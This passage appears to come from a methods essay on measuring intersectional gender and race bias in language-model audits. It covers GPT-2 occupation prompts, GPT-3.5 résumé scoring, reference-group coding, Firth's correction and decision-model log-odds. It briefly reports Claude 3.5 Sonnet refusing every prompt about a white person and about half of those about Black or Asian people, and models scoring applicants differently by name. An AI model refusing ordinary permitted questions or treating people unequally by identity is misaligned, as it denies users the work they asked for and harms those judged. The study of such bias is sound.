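Kirk and colleagues also compared GPT-2's answers with 2019 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, matching 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to official categories. GPT-2 followed the real gender split closely and was, if anything, less segregated. Its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women hold under a quarter of the posts, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they hold over three quarters. But it concentrated women in too few jobs, with the top five covering 41% of its answers for women, compared with 17% of American women workers.

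None of this helps with the interactions, because the official data gave each job's gender split and ethnic split but not the two combined. The researchers therefore assumed the same percentage of women in every ethnic group within a job. A benchmark built that way has almost no interaction between gender and ethnicity in any job, whatever the real labour market looks like. It can show whether GPT-2 exaggerates the gender gap among nurses, but not whether the extra shift for Hispanic women reflects the US labour market or something peculiar to the model.

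### Labels change the sentence as well as the person

The regression attributes any difference between completions of "The man works as a" and "The white man works as a" to being white. But the difference could also come from the added word "white", which is unusual in this context. *Marked Personas* (2023) draws on older work in linguistics which found that American texts usually mention race only when a person is not white, and treat men as the default gender. Texts that say "the white man" are often about race, and a model trained on them may continue the second sentence differently for that reason.

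The study's figures suggest that this matters. The coefficient on "white" was significant for 49% of jobs, but it would have been close to zero for every job if GPT-2 had treated "man" as meaning "white man". The coefficient on "straight" was significant for 44%, although most men are straight and a reader would assume it without being told.

The interaction is less exposed to this problem than the simple effects. It subtracts one gender gap from another, so any effect an added label has equally on "man" and "woman" cancels out, leaving only the effects that differ between them. The interaction for white women gives a rough idea of how large these remaining effects are, because it compares two ways of describing people whom most American texts would leave unlabelled. It was significant for 16% of jobs, about three times the rate expected by chance.

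A cleaner test subtracts the interaction coefficient for white women from the one for Black women. This cancels out the plain prompts and leaves a comparison of four prompts that all include an ethnic label. The test can use the same data, with "white man" as the reference group. The auditor has to recompute the standard error from the cell counts, because the two published interactions share the plain "man" and "woman" prompts, which makes their errors correlated.

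The problem is harder to fix for sexuality, because the prompts used "gay" for men and "lesbian" for women. The interaction labelled "woman:lesbian" therefore combines a change of gender with a change of word. *WinoQueer* (2023), a benchmark of bias against LGBTQ+ people, makes the same pairing, though it acknowledges that many women call themselves gay and that "gay" was only the closest analogy to "lesbian". Its Dutch successor, *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), never pairs "gay" with women's names or "lesbian" with men's, and warns that the scores for both groups may partly reflect the gender of the names.

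In the GPT-2 study, the interaction term for lesbian women was significant for 35% of jobs and the one for straight women for 26%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that some intersections are more salient than others. The difference could also come from the wording, since the prompts use "straight" for both sexes but "gay" for men and "lesbian" for women. Another 7,000 completions of "The gay woman works as a" would have helped test this. The gap between "gay woman" and "lesbian woman" would measure the effect of the word alone, at least among women, and "gay woman" could then be paired with "gay man" in the regression. The design still could not be fully crossed, because few texts contain the phrase "lesbian man".

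The researchers were aware of the general problem. GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. They calculated that every Buddhist centre in the United States would need more than 70 monks to match that rate, and remarked that practising a religion differs from "being specifically called a Buddhist in text". Their prompts with names support this point. When a first name replaced the label, GPT-2 gave men and women from all five regions similar jobs, led by "writer" and "consultant". An auditor can deliberately vary how a prompt signals identity, as *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) does by using both explicit descriptors and a set of surnames for each racial or ethnic group.

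All 28 prompts also use the same sentence template, which Kirk and colleagues kept fixed so that the grammar would not add noise. Drawing 7,000 samples from one prompt measures that prompt very precisely, but the standard errors don't measure how the result would change with "is employed as" or "earns a living as". *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made small edits to templates on four language tasks, and the measured bias varied widely and in both directions. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found a gender bias in the model BERT with its indirect templates but none with its direct ones.

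### Hundreds of tests and small counts

Multiplying the jobs by the labels gives 826 interaction coefficients, of which about 230 were significant. If every true interaction were zero, about 41 would still pass the threshold of p < 0.05. Chance therefore cannot explain the total, but it may explain any particular significant coefficient, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests.

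The tests also depend on one another. GPT-2 usually names one job per sentence, so a prompt that produces more waitresses must produce fewer other jobs overall, which affects the regressions for those jobs. Within a regression, every interaction is estimated by subtracting the same gap between plain "woman" and plain "man". If that gap is too large by chance, all the interaction estimates are off in the same direction. A single multinomial model, which treats all the jobs as alternatives, would account for the dependence between jobs but not the dependence between interactions.

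The regressions have the least power for rare jobs. A job that barely passes the cut-off has, on average, 17.5 mentions in each labelled cell, whichever type of identity is involved. The interaction between four such cells has a standard error of √(4/17.5) = 0.48, so it has to reach about 0.94, an odds ratio of 2.6, to be significant. Most jobs are spread unevenly across the cells. If 65 of the 70 mentions were for women and 5 for men, with each group split equally between the two labels, the standard error would be 0.93 and the interaction would need an odds ratio above 6.

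### When a coefficient has no finite value

Kirk and colleagues report that some of the 262 regressions did not converge because the job varied too little across groups. The usual cause is separation, which occurs when some combination of the predictors divides the "yes" answers perfectly, or nearly so, from the "no" answers. In an audit with dummy variables, one group with no "yes" answers is enough, because its log-odds are minus infinity. If GPT-2 never calls a plain "man" a nun, for example, a log-odds estimate of −15 fits slightly better than −10, and −20 better still, so the software keeps lowering the estimate until it stops at an arbitrary point.

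Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, give an example from basketball. By early December 2014 the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games that season, and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. A logistic regression estimated Philadelphia's strength relative to San Antonio as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and the software gave no warning. This is the most extreme contrast in the data, but it is not significant under a Wald test because the standard error grows much faster than the estimate.

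Something similar probably happened in the GPT-2 study. Each regression's constant is the log-odds of a job for the plain "man". For jobs this uncommon, it lies so far below zero that a single mention would make it significant. Yet the constant was not significant in 5% to 10% of the regressions, or about 20 of the 262, most likely because GPT-2 never gave those jobs to a plain "man". He is the reference group, so every coefficient in such a regression is a comparison with an empty cell, and none has a finite value. Kirk and colleagues confirm that the failed regressions are those with no significant coefficients. Jobs that GPT-2 gave only to particular identities would then count as jobs on which identity had no effect.

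Failure to converge is also an unreliable sign of separation. The simulation study *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* found that convergence checks often miss separation, and that discarding the separated datasets distorts the results considerably even when they make up only about 5% of the total. Auditors should expect separation. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) calls it surprisingly common in applied work, especially with binary predictors, which are the only predictors in an audit of this kind. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* attributes separation mainly to strong effects and little information, such as a rare outcome, both of which are present for rare jobs with strong stereotypes.

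### Firth's correction

David Firth proposed the standard remedy for infinite coefficients in 1993. It adds a penalty term, ½·ln|XᵀWX|, to the log-likelihood. The determinant measures how much information the data carry about the coefficients. As any coefficient approaches infinity, the determinant falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so an infinite coefficient can never maximise the penalised log-likelihood. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are always finite, as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) note in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* that, for a saturated regression with an interaction, the correction gives the same result as the common fix of adding one half to every count.

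Suppose GPT-2 answers "monk" for 250 of 6,250 Buddhist men, which matches the 4% in the study. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it answers "monk" for 25 of 6,250 Buddhist women and never when the prompt says only "man" or "woman".

| Cell | "Monk" | With one half added | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 0 | 0.5 | −9.43 |
| Woman | 0 | 0.5 | −9.43 |
| Buddhist man | 250 | 250.5 | −3.18 |
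| Buddhist woman | 25 | 25.5 | −5.50 |

All four coefficients are now finite. The Buddhist effect among men is +6.26, the woman effect is 0, and the interaction is −5.50 − (−3.18) = −2.32. The interaction's standard error is about 2.0, nearly all of it from the halves added to the two cells without monks, so the interaction is only 1.15 standard errors from zero. The gender gap among Buddhists is also −2.32, but its standard error is 0.21, which puts it about 11 standard errors from zero. The interaction compares this gap with the gap between plain men and plain women, and the data contain almost no information about the second gap because neither of those cells has any monks. Firth's correction lets the software report this uncertainty accurately but cannot remove it. An auditor interested in monks would do better to compare Buddhists with Christians, because the cells for men in both groups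 contain some monks.

The correction also pulls every predicted rate towards 50%, because it adds equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. This is harmless in a cell of 6,250 but harmful in a small one. Hashibe and colleagues studied infections after joint surgery, where one of six high-risk smokers had an infection. The correction raised that cell's rate from 16.7% to 21.4% (1.5/7). The estimated infection rate if all 2,717 patients smoked rose from 1.71% to 2.16%. Hashibe and colleagues suggest fixes that bring the average prediction back to the observed rate. Kosmidis and Firth warn that the usual confidence interval will always miss a large enough true coefficient, because a finite dataset allows only finitely many corrected estimates.

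Collecting more data is the other obvious response, and it is easy for an auditor. *Bring More Data!* compared this strategy with Firth's correction and found that it works adequately but needs far more observations for the same precision. With GPT-2, more data may not help at all. At the default settings, the model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from its 50 likeliest candidates. If "nun" is not among the 50 after "The man works as a", GPT-2 will never produce it there, however many completions the auditor requests. An auditor with access to the model's weights can instead read the probabilities directly, including those below the cut-off.

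### Jobs in newer models

Chat models give more uniform answers than GPT-2 did, so empty and full cells are likely to be more common in audits of them. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent workers in 41 occupations, and they mostly gave each occupation one dominant gender. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 100% of men and 80% of women engineers. The log-odds for the men are infinite, so an ordinary regression of "engineer" on gender has no finite solution, even though the two percentages clearly differ.

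The same model refused every prompt about a white person, half of those about Black people and 48% of those about Asian people. A regression on the jobs alone would silently drop the refusals and compare only the remaining answers. Refusals can also depend on wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities including how intelligent their inhabitants are. Reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate on that question from 10% to 61%, while the ratings it did give stayed close together. An auditor would need one regression for whether the model answers and another for what it answers.

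The direction of the bias does not carry over from 2021 either. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites work in which commercial models consistently favoured women when ranking résumés, possibly because later training overcorrected. A small coefficient may also miss bias that does not appear in the model's text. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing a user's race or gender affected how much expertise models internally attributed to the user but hardly changed the reading level of their replies. A regression on the replies would have found almost nothing.

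## Résumé scores and the choice of reference group

The GPT-2 regressions had a natural reference group, the prompt with no label. Audits of résumé screening rarely have one, because applicants' names usually suggest a gender and an ethnicity. The auditor has to choose one of the compared groups as the reference, and that choice determines which coefficients the software reports.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3-70b. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores than men with comparable résumés, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. With a fixed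 pass mark, the gaps changed hiring rates by roughly one to three percentage points.

Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are weak evidence about current screening tools. The audit is still a good example because the 2024 preprint by An, Huang and colleagues, which covers only GPT-3.5, includes every number needed to rebuild the regression with a different reference group.

### Six published gaps and one missing interaction

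The researchers collected 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They built fictitious applicants in five states by drawing work histories, education and skills at random from the real ones. Each applicant then got a random name typical of a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man, in equal numbers, and GPT-3.5 scored the résumé from 0 to 100. Since the names were random, the four groups were equally qualified on average, and a gap in average scores comes from the name. (What else a name signals, and how repeated names affect the standard errors, are problems for any audit of this kind.)

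The preprint has three regressions, which differ only in how they group the applicants.

| Comparison | Gap in score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All women and Black men vs white men | +0.099 | < 0.05 |
| Women vs men | +0.452 | < 0.001 |
| Black vs white applicants | −0.074 | < 0.1 |
| Black women vs white men | +0.379 | < 0.001 |
| White women vs white men | +0.223 | < 0.001 |
| Black men vs white men | −0.303 | < 0.001 |

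These models are linear, so their coefficients are in points on the 100-point scale and don't need to be exponentiated. The algebra of reference groups is the same in a logistic regression, except that the coefficients are in log-odds.

None of the three regressions includes a product term, but the last three rows determine it. With white men as the reference group, b1 = +0.223 for women and b2 = −0.303 for Black applicants. The additive prediction for Black women is 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080, slightly below white men. They actually scored 0.379 above white men, so

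b3 = 0.379 − (−0.080) = +0.459.

The interaction is larger than any of the three group gaps that produce it. The preprint does not report its standard error, but this can be estimated roughly from the significance levels. The race gap of −0.074 was significant at 10% and apparently not at 5%, so its standard error is about 0.04. Applying Gelman's factor of two for balanced designs gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the interaction, which is therefore five to six standard errors from zero.

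The +0.459 applies only to GPT-3.5. For the other four models, even the sign of the interaction can't be determined from the published summary. For example, if a model gave white women +0.5, Black men −0.3 and Black women +0.1 relative to white men, women would outscore men in both ethnic groups and Black men would trail white men, as in the summary, but the interaction would be 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1.

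### Changing the reference group

To make white women the reference group, the auditor replaces the dummy Woman with a dummy Man, which equals 1 − Woman. Substituting this into the formula gives

score = (b0 + b1) − b1·Man + (b2 + b3)·Black − b3·Man·Black

When the reference gender changes from men to women, the gender and interaction coefficients keep their size and change sign. The race coefficient changes from b2, the race gap among men, to b2 + b3, the race gap among women. The same method gives the coefficients for the other two reference groups.

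| Reference group | Gender coefficient | Race coefficient | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | Woman: +0.223 | Black: −0.303 | +0.459 |
| White women | Man: −0.223 | Black: +0.156 | −0.459 |
| Black men | Woman: +0.682 | White: +0.303 | −0.459 |
| Black women | Man: −0.682 | White: −0.156 | +0.459 |

All four rows describe the same scores and predict the same four averages, but the coefficient labelled "Black" is −0.303 in the first row and +0.156 in the second. Both coefficients are simple effects, each applying to one gender, which the label omits. If one auditor used the first row and another used the second, and both read the coefficient as "the effect of being Black", they would reach opposite conclusions.

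The interaction is a difference between two gaps, so changing the reference value of one attribute reverses the order of subtraction and flips the sign. Changing both reference values restores the original sign. The interaction's standard error and p-value stay the same in every case. In a logistic regression, flipping the sign turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, so 0.58 in one audit report and 1.71 in another can be the same finding.

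The invented fraud-check audit shows how much the separate coefficients can depend on the reference group. With majority men as the reference, gender and ethnicity each had a coefficient of +0.539 and the interaction was −0.539. With minority women as the reference, the interaction is still −0.539, but the gender and ethnicity coefficients are zero because majority women and minority men have the same 30% rate as minority women. An auditor could report from the first version that both attributes matter, and from the second that they matter only in combination. Similarly, in the "intersectional" scenario of Kanubala and Valera's loan simulation, the interaction was 2.00 and the gender and race coefficients were zero, but those two coefficients would be nonzero if the group treated differently were the reference.

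### Average effects and sum-to-zero coding

The pooled gaps in the preprint are averages of the simple effects. The average is (0.223 + 0.682)/2 = 0.4525 for women and (−0.303 + 0.156)/2 = −0.0735 for Black applicants, which match the published +0.452 and −0.074 to within rounding.

The gender average is a reasonable summary of at least the direction of the gap, because women outscored men in both ethnic groups. The race average combines gaps in opposite directions, since Black men scored 0.303 below white men and Black women scored 0.156 above white women. A company that tested GPT-3.5 for racial bias alone would have found a gap of 0.074 points, not significant at 5%, although the penalty for Black men was four times as large. The +0.099 for "minority" applicants is an even worse summary. It averages +0.379 for Black women, +0.223 for white women and −0.303 for Black men, so a model that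 marks Black men down appears to favour minorities.

An auditor can get these averages and the interaction from one regression by coding the dummies as −½ and +½. This is one version of sum-to-zero coding, and another uses −1 and +1. Zhao and Ding (2021) prove in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* that sum-to-zero coding and ordinary 0/1 dummies give the same interaction up to a scaling factor and differ only in how they weight the simple effects. The coefficients for the GPT-3.5 scores, with white men's average set to zero, are as follows.

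| Coding | Constant | Woman | Black | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | +0.223 | −0.303 | +0.459 |
| −½ and +½ | +0.075 | +0.452 | −0.074 | +0.459 |
| −1 and +1 | +0.075 | +0.226 | −0.037 | +0.115 |

In the last row, the two values of each attribute are two units apart, so the main effects are half the average gaps and the interaction is a quarter of its usual size. Some statistics programs use this coding by default for an analysis of variance. An interaction of 0.115 in one audit and 0.459 in another may therefore be the same result under different codings.

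The average can also weight the groups unequally. A regression without the product term still returns these equal-weighted averages when all groups are the same size, as they were here. With unequal groups, it weights the simple effects by how precisely they are estimated. If 80% of the résumés had carried white names, with women and men equally common, the coefficient for women without the product term would be 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 0.682 = +0.315. The coefficient would change even though the model under audit stayed the same.

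Zhao and Ding suggest choosing the weights deliberately. To describe a company where a fifth of applicants are Black, the auditor can code white applicants as −0.2 and Black applicants as +0.8 and keep the product term. The coefficient for women is then +0.315 whatever the mix in the test data. This number would be useful for that company but not for one with a different applicant pool.

### More than two categories

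With two genders and two ethnicities, the model has one interaction coefficient, and changing the reference group can change only its sign. With three or more ethnicities, there are several interaction coefficients, and changing the reference group can also change their sizes.

Suppose the audit had included Asian applicants and Asian women had outscored Asian men by 0.500 points, while the gaps for the other two groups stayed as measured. Each interaction is the gender gap in one ethnic group minus the gender gap in the reference group.

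| Ethnicity | Women minus men | Interaction, white reference | Interaction, Black reference | Interaction, Asian reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | +0.223 | none | −0.459 | −0.277 |
| Black | +0.682 | +0.459 | none | +0.182 |
| Asian (invented) | +0.500 | +0.277 | −0.182 | none |

The Asian interaction is +0.277 with white applicants as the reference group and −0.182 with Black applicants as the reference group. If both estimates had a standard error of 0.1, only the first would be significant at the 5% level. A count of significant interactions, such as the one for the GPT-2 occupations, therefore depends on the reference group. The joint test of all the interactions gives the same result whichever group is the reference, so an auditor with several ethnicities should run that test first.

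Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, developed an interaction measure for attributes with no obvious reference category. They were studying surveys in which people choose between hypothetical candidates whose attributes vary at random. In their main example, voters in Uganda compared presidential candidates who differed in ethnicity, political record, platform and education. Political record had seven categories, none of them an obvious reference, and Egami and Imai note that gender, race, religion and occupation have the same problem.

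The conventional interaction starts with the gap between a combination and the reference group, and subtracts the simple effects at the reference values. Egami and Imai subtract the average effects instead. For Black women compared with white men, using equal weights and only the two real ethnic groups, this gives

0.379 − 0.4525 − (−0.0735) = 0.

The measure is zero for Black women even though race and gender interact in these scores. The average effects leave out +0.115 for both Black women and white men, so the difference between those two groups is zero. They leave out −0.115 for both white women and Black men, so each of those groups is at −0.23 relative to white men. The measure is zero for every combination only when the conventional interactions are all zero as well. An auditor with a two-by-two design gains little from the measure, and a headline figure of zero for Black women would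 mislead most readers.

It becomes useful when there are more groups. In the three-ethnicity example, the amounts left over for women are −0.123 for white, +0.107 for Black and +0.016 for Asian applicants, and men have the same amounts with the opposite sign. Neither these numbers nor the differences between them depend on a reference group, and every combination has a value. With the conventional interaction, every combination that includes a reference category is zero by construction, so half the table or more is fixed before the analysis begins.

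The drawback is that the result depends on the mix of groups, because an average effect needs weights. If the three-ethnicity audit were 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Asian, the amount left over for Black women would rise from +0.107 to +0.156. Egami and Imai suggest using the mix in the population of interest. They also accept the conventional version, which measures how much the gender gap differs between two named groups. Most hiring audits are meant to measure that difference, so auditors can keep the product term as long as they state the reference group.

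The advantage is greater when an auditor picks a few interactions from hundreds using a penalised regression, which shrinks coefficients and sets small ones to zero. The penalty would select different interactions for different reference groups if it were applied to ordinary dummies. Egami and Imai apply it to differences between their own coefficients, so the selection does not depend on the reference group.

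An and colleagues split their résumés by a third attribute, state, and found that GPT-3.5 favored women more and penalized Black men less in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas. They call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five states and the prompts did not mention politics. Showing that the gender and race pattern differs between the two sets of states requires a separate test of the three-way interaction between gender, race and state.

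### White men as the default

The convention Crenshaw criticised, treating white men as the norm, is widespread in published regressions. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, looked at recent regression tables in two leading American journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of 132 tables with a race variable, 92% used a reference group that included white people. Of 230 tables with a gender variable, 76% used men. Only about half of the race tables and a fifth of the gender tables named the reference group.

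They make two arguments against this default. One is that it presents the dominant group as normal and everyone else as a deviation, which earlier psychological research suggests can reinforce stereotypes. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" led readers to think boys were better. They don't test whether regression tables have a similar effect on readers, so this is the weaker argument.

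The other argument is practical. A regression table has standard errors only for comparisons with the reference group. In the résumé audit, the largest gap between any two groups in the GPT-3.5 scores is 0.682, between Black women and Black men. It doesn't appear in the preprint's main results, because white men are the reference in every comparison of the four groups. Readers can work out the gap's size but not its exact standard error. A product term makes this worse, because readers then need all four coefficients to find the average for Black women, more than for any other group, and research on disadvantage is usually about them.

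Johfre and Freese recommend a reference group when one category really is a starting point, such as the control group in an experiment. The equivalent in a résumé audit would be a résumé without a name. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, tried this with GPT-3.5, using the labels "Anonymous" and "Anonymized". Scores under the two labels were quite different from each other and from the scores of the named résumés, so the researchers dropped both labels. A résumé headed "Anonymous" is apparently not neutral input for a language model, just as "the man" and "the white man" were different prompts for GPT-2.

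Where no category is a natural starting point, the recommendation is to choose the reference group that makes the coefficients positive, because readers find positive numbers easier. For the GPT-3.5 scores, that group is Black men, who scored lowest. With one dummy per group, the coefficients are +0.303 for white men, +0.526 for white women and +0.682 for Black women. The rule fails for the version with a product term, because all four possible reference groups give at least one negative coefficient.

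The published table can also drop the reference group and compare each group with the overall average. Black women are then at +0.304, white women at +0.148, white men at −0.075 and Black men at −0.378. This makes the ranking clear, including white men's place as third of four, which is easy to miss when they are the reference group. The table doesn't show the interaction, which should go on a separate line with its own standard error.

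### Four names per group

Armstrong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, and the main text of their paper reports no significant interaction between race and gender. They used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. GPT-3.5 scored one résumé for each of ten occupations under every name, 50 times with each of three prompts, for a total of 48,000 scores. The prompts asked for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring. The researchers analyzed the scores with a linear mixed model that had a product term for race and gender and a random term for each name.

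On the overall rating, white names scored 1.141 points higher than Asian names, 0.910 higher than Black names and 0.752 higher than Hispanic names. On the interview prompt, women scored 0.277 lower than men, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). Neither effect appeared on the hiring prompt.

The researchers describe these as general differences between white and other names, but the model also includes the product of race and gender. If the software used ordinary 0/1 dummies with men as the reference, 0.910 is the gap between white and Black men only, and 0.277 is the gap between white women and white men. The race gap would then agree in direction with the preprint's −0.303 for Black men, but the gender gap would disagree with its +0.223 for white women.

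Failing to find a significant interaction is weak evidence that no interaction exists. A gap of 0.910 with p = 0.004 implies a standard error of about 0.32. The interaction involves four groups instead of two, so its standard error is at least 0.45, or 1.4 times as large. If the true interaction were the +0.459 from the other audit, it would be about one standard error from zero, and the test would detect it about one time in five. Running each prompt 500 times instead of 50 would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four names per group.

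The paper also describes an interaction in words. GPT-3.5 wrote 320 résumés, ten for each name, and gave women less work experience than men in every ethnic group except Asian. The supporting figures in the text are 16 fewer months of experience for women and 18 fewer for Asian names. These are separate effects, and neither measures whether the gender gap differs for Asian names.

*Fragile preferences* describes earlier findings on gender as mixed, with more recent evaluations leaning towards women. It also found that when a model chooses between two candidates, their order can matter far more than their gender. GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in the position it favoured in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. Both GPT-3.5 audits avoided this problem by scoring résumés one at a time.

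### An audit without a regression

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, reach a conclusion about Black men without using regression. They tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They compared 554 résumés, each under 80 different names, with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description, then used a chi-square test to check whether one group was over-represented among them. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison between groups had 27 tests. The original paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), reports more than three million comparisons of résumés with job descriptions.

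| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men vs women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White vs Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Black women vs Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men vs Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, men's names did better than women's, but among Black applicants women's names did better than men's. This reversal would be very unlikely if gender had the same effect in both ethnic groups. It points to an interaction in the same direction as the GPT-3.5 one, with the gender gap more favourable to women among Black applicants than among white ones. Black men did worst in both systems, although the systems are of very different kinds. White women outscored white men with GPT-3.5, but apparently not here.

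These percentages can't show the size of the interaction because they are shares of tests, and each test counts the same however large the gap between the groups. The white names were also about five and a half times as frequent as the Black names in a large body of text, a difference chosen to mirror the population, so part of the race gap may reflect familiarity with the names.

The design also makes the interaction hard to estimate. Wilson and Caliskan compared the groups in pairs, selecting the top 10% separately within each pair, and left out pairs that share neither attribute, such as white women and Black men. A group's selection rate depends on which group it is paired with, so rates from different pairs don't belong in one regression. Putting all four groups in a single pool for each job would have produced four comparable selection rates, from which the interaction could be estimated.

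## Yes-or-no decisions and the choice of scale

The résumé audits produced scores and rankings, but an applicant for a mortgage or a visa gets a yes or a no. A language model assigns a probability to each answer before it writes one. An auditor who can read those probabilities can estimate how often the model would answer "yes" without sampling thousands of answers. The auditor still has to choose whether to measure gaps between groups in percentage points or in log-odds, and this choice can change the sign of an interaction.

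### Seventy decisions about a person

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, then a current model from their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 96 question templates and kept 70, on decisions such as mortgages, parole, organ transplants and going on a date. In every template, "yes" was the better outcome for the person described. They filled each one with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions.

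For each question, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" and converted the result to log-odds. They then fitted a linear regression with dummy variables for gender and race and a term for age, using a 60-year-old white man as the reference. They chose 60 because it was the average age in the test, so its standardised value is zero. The outcome is already in log-odds, so this is not a logistic regression, but its coefficients are interpreted the same way. A coefficient of +1.0 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

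Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and it disfavoured people over 60. The race and gender gaps were mostly smaller when a name replaced the explicit labels, and the gap for Black applicants was no longer significant. This may be partly because the names were a weak signal of race, since human raters recognised the intended race of only 58% of the Black names. These results are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced Claude 2.0.

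In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) reran the test in October 2026 on six "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed options. An application then acts on the most likely one. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is closed. The other five are open: pplx-decider (Perplexity), clef-flash (Cloudflare), granite-switch (IBM), Kev (Jared Palmer) and d1 (Liquid AI). Havinga sent each model the same 9,450 texts and regressed the log-odds of "yes" on gender, race and age, again with a 60-year-old white man as the reference.

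| Model | Woman | Non-binary person | Each extra decade of age | Range over four non-white groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | +0.050 | +0.046 | −0.009 | +0.001 to +0.109 |
| pplx-decider | +0.080 | +0.210 | −0.008 | −0.012 to +0.196 |
| clef-flash | +0.097 | +0.145 | −0.022 | +0.057 to +0.158 |
| granite-switch | +0.082 | +0.126 | −0.040 | +0.090 to +0.134 |
| Kev | +0.058 | +0.060 | −0.004 | +0.016 to +0.079 |
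| d1 | +0.018 | +0.024 | −0.001 | +0.009 to +0.048 |

Five of the six models, all except d1, gave women a significantly higher chance of the favourable answer, the same direction as for Claude 2.0. The gaps are small. The largest gender gap, in clef-flash, is 1.5 percentage points for women and 2.2 for non-binary people. Age matters more than gender in granite-switch, where the log-odds are 0.32 lower for the oldest applicants than for the youngest, an 80-year difference.

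### Random effects

Because 135 questions share each template, both studies add random effects to the regression. A random intercept gives each decision its own baseline, since a model may approve nearly every refund but few security clearances. A random slope gives each decision its own gender gap. The regression treats the 70 gaps as draws from a normal distribution. It estimates the distribution's mean, which is the published coefficient, and its spread, which largely determines the standard error.

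For clef-flash, the 95% interval for women runs from 0.055 to 0.139, which implies a standard error of 0.021. With 70 decisions, the gaps between women and men must have a standard deviation of about 0.021 × √70 = 0.18, nearly twice their mean. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about three decisions in ten favour men. Adding more decisions would narrow the interval, but adding more ages or racial groups to the same templates would hardly do so.

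Havinga included random slopes for gender only, while Tamkin and colleagues also included them for race and age. The published interval for age in granite-switch, −0.042 to −0.037, is therefore calculated as if age had the same effect in all 70 decisions, and is probably too narrow for claims about decisions in general.

The auditor doesn't need mixed-model software. They can subtract the man's log-odds from the woman's for each combination of decision, age and race, average the differences within each decision, and treat the 70 averages as the data. In both studies, this gave nearly the same estimates as the mixed model.

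### What a model without a gender-race term assumes

Neither study fits an interaction between gender and race. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding interaction terms in future work. They do fit interactions between an attribute and a decision, which show, for example, whether the race gap is larger for visas than for loans.

A regression with main effects only assumes the same gender gap in log-odds for every race and age. With cells of equal size, its coefficient for women is the average gap, not the gap between white women and white men aged 60. The +0.082 for granite-switch could come from a gap of +0.082 in every racial group, or from a gap of +0.41 among Black applicants and none in the other four groups (0.41/5 = 0.082).

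The same limit applies to the remedies that Tamkin and colleagues tested. When they added a statement that the law forbids discrimination, the average gap across seven attributes fell to about 0.15 in log-odds, and the answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. Without an interaction term, nobody can tell whether the gap narrowed as much for Black women as for Black men.

The missing terms would be easy to estimate. Three genders and five racial groups make 15 cells and require eight interaction coefficients. For each decision and age, the auditor takes the Black woman's log-odds minus the Black man's, subtracts the same gap for white applicants, and then averages over the ages. This gives 70 numbers for one interaction, one for each decision. Havinga has published every answer from the five open models, so another researcher could do this without running them again.

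### The same rates, with opposite signs

Suppose the invented fraud-check chatbot now flags 41% of minority women, while the other rates stay at 20% for majority men and 30% for both majority women and minority men. The additive prediction for minority women depends on the scale on which the effects are added.

| Scale | Additive prediction | Interaction at an observed 41% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 40.0% | +1.0 point |
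| Log-odds | 42.4% | −0.056 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 45.0% | −0.093 |

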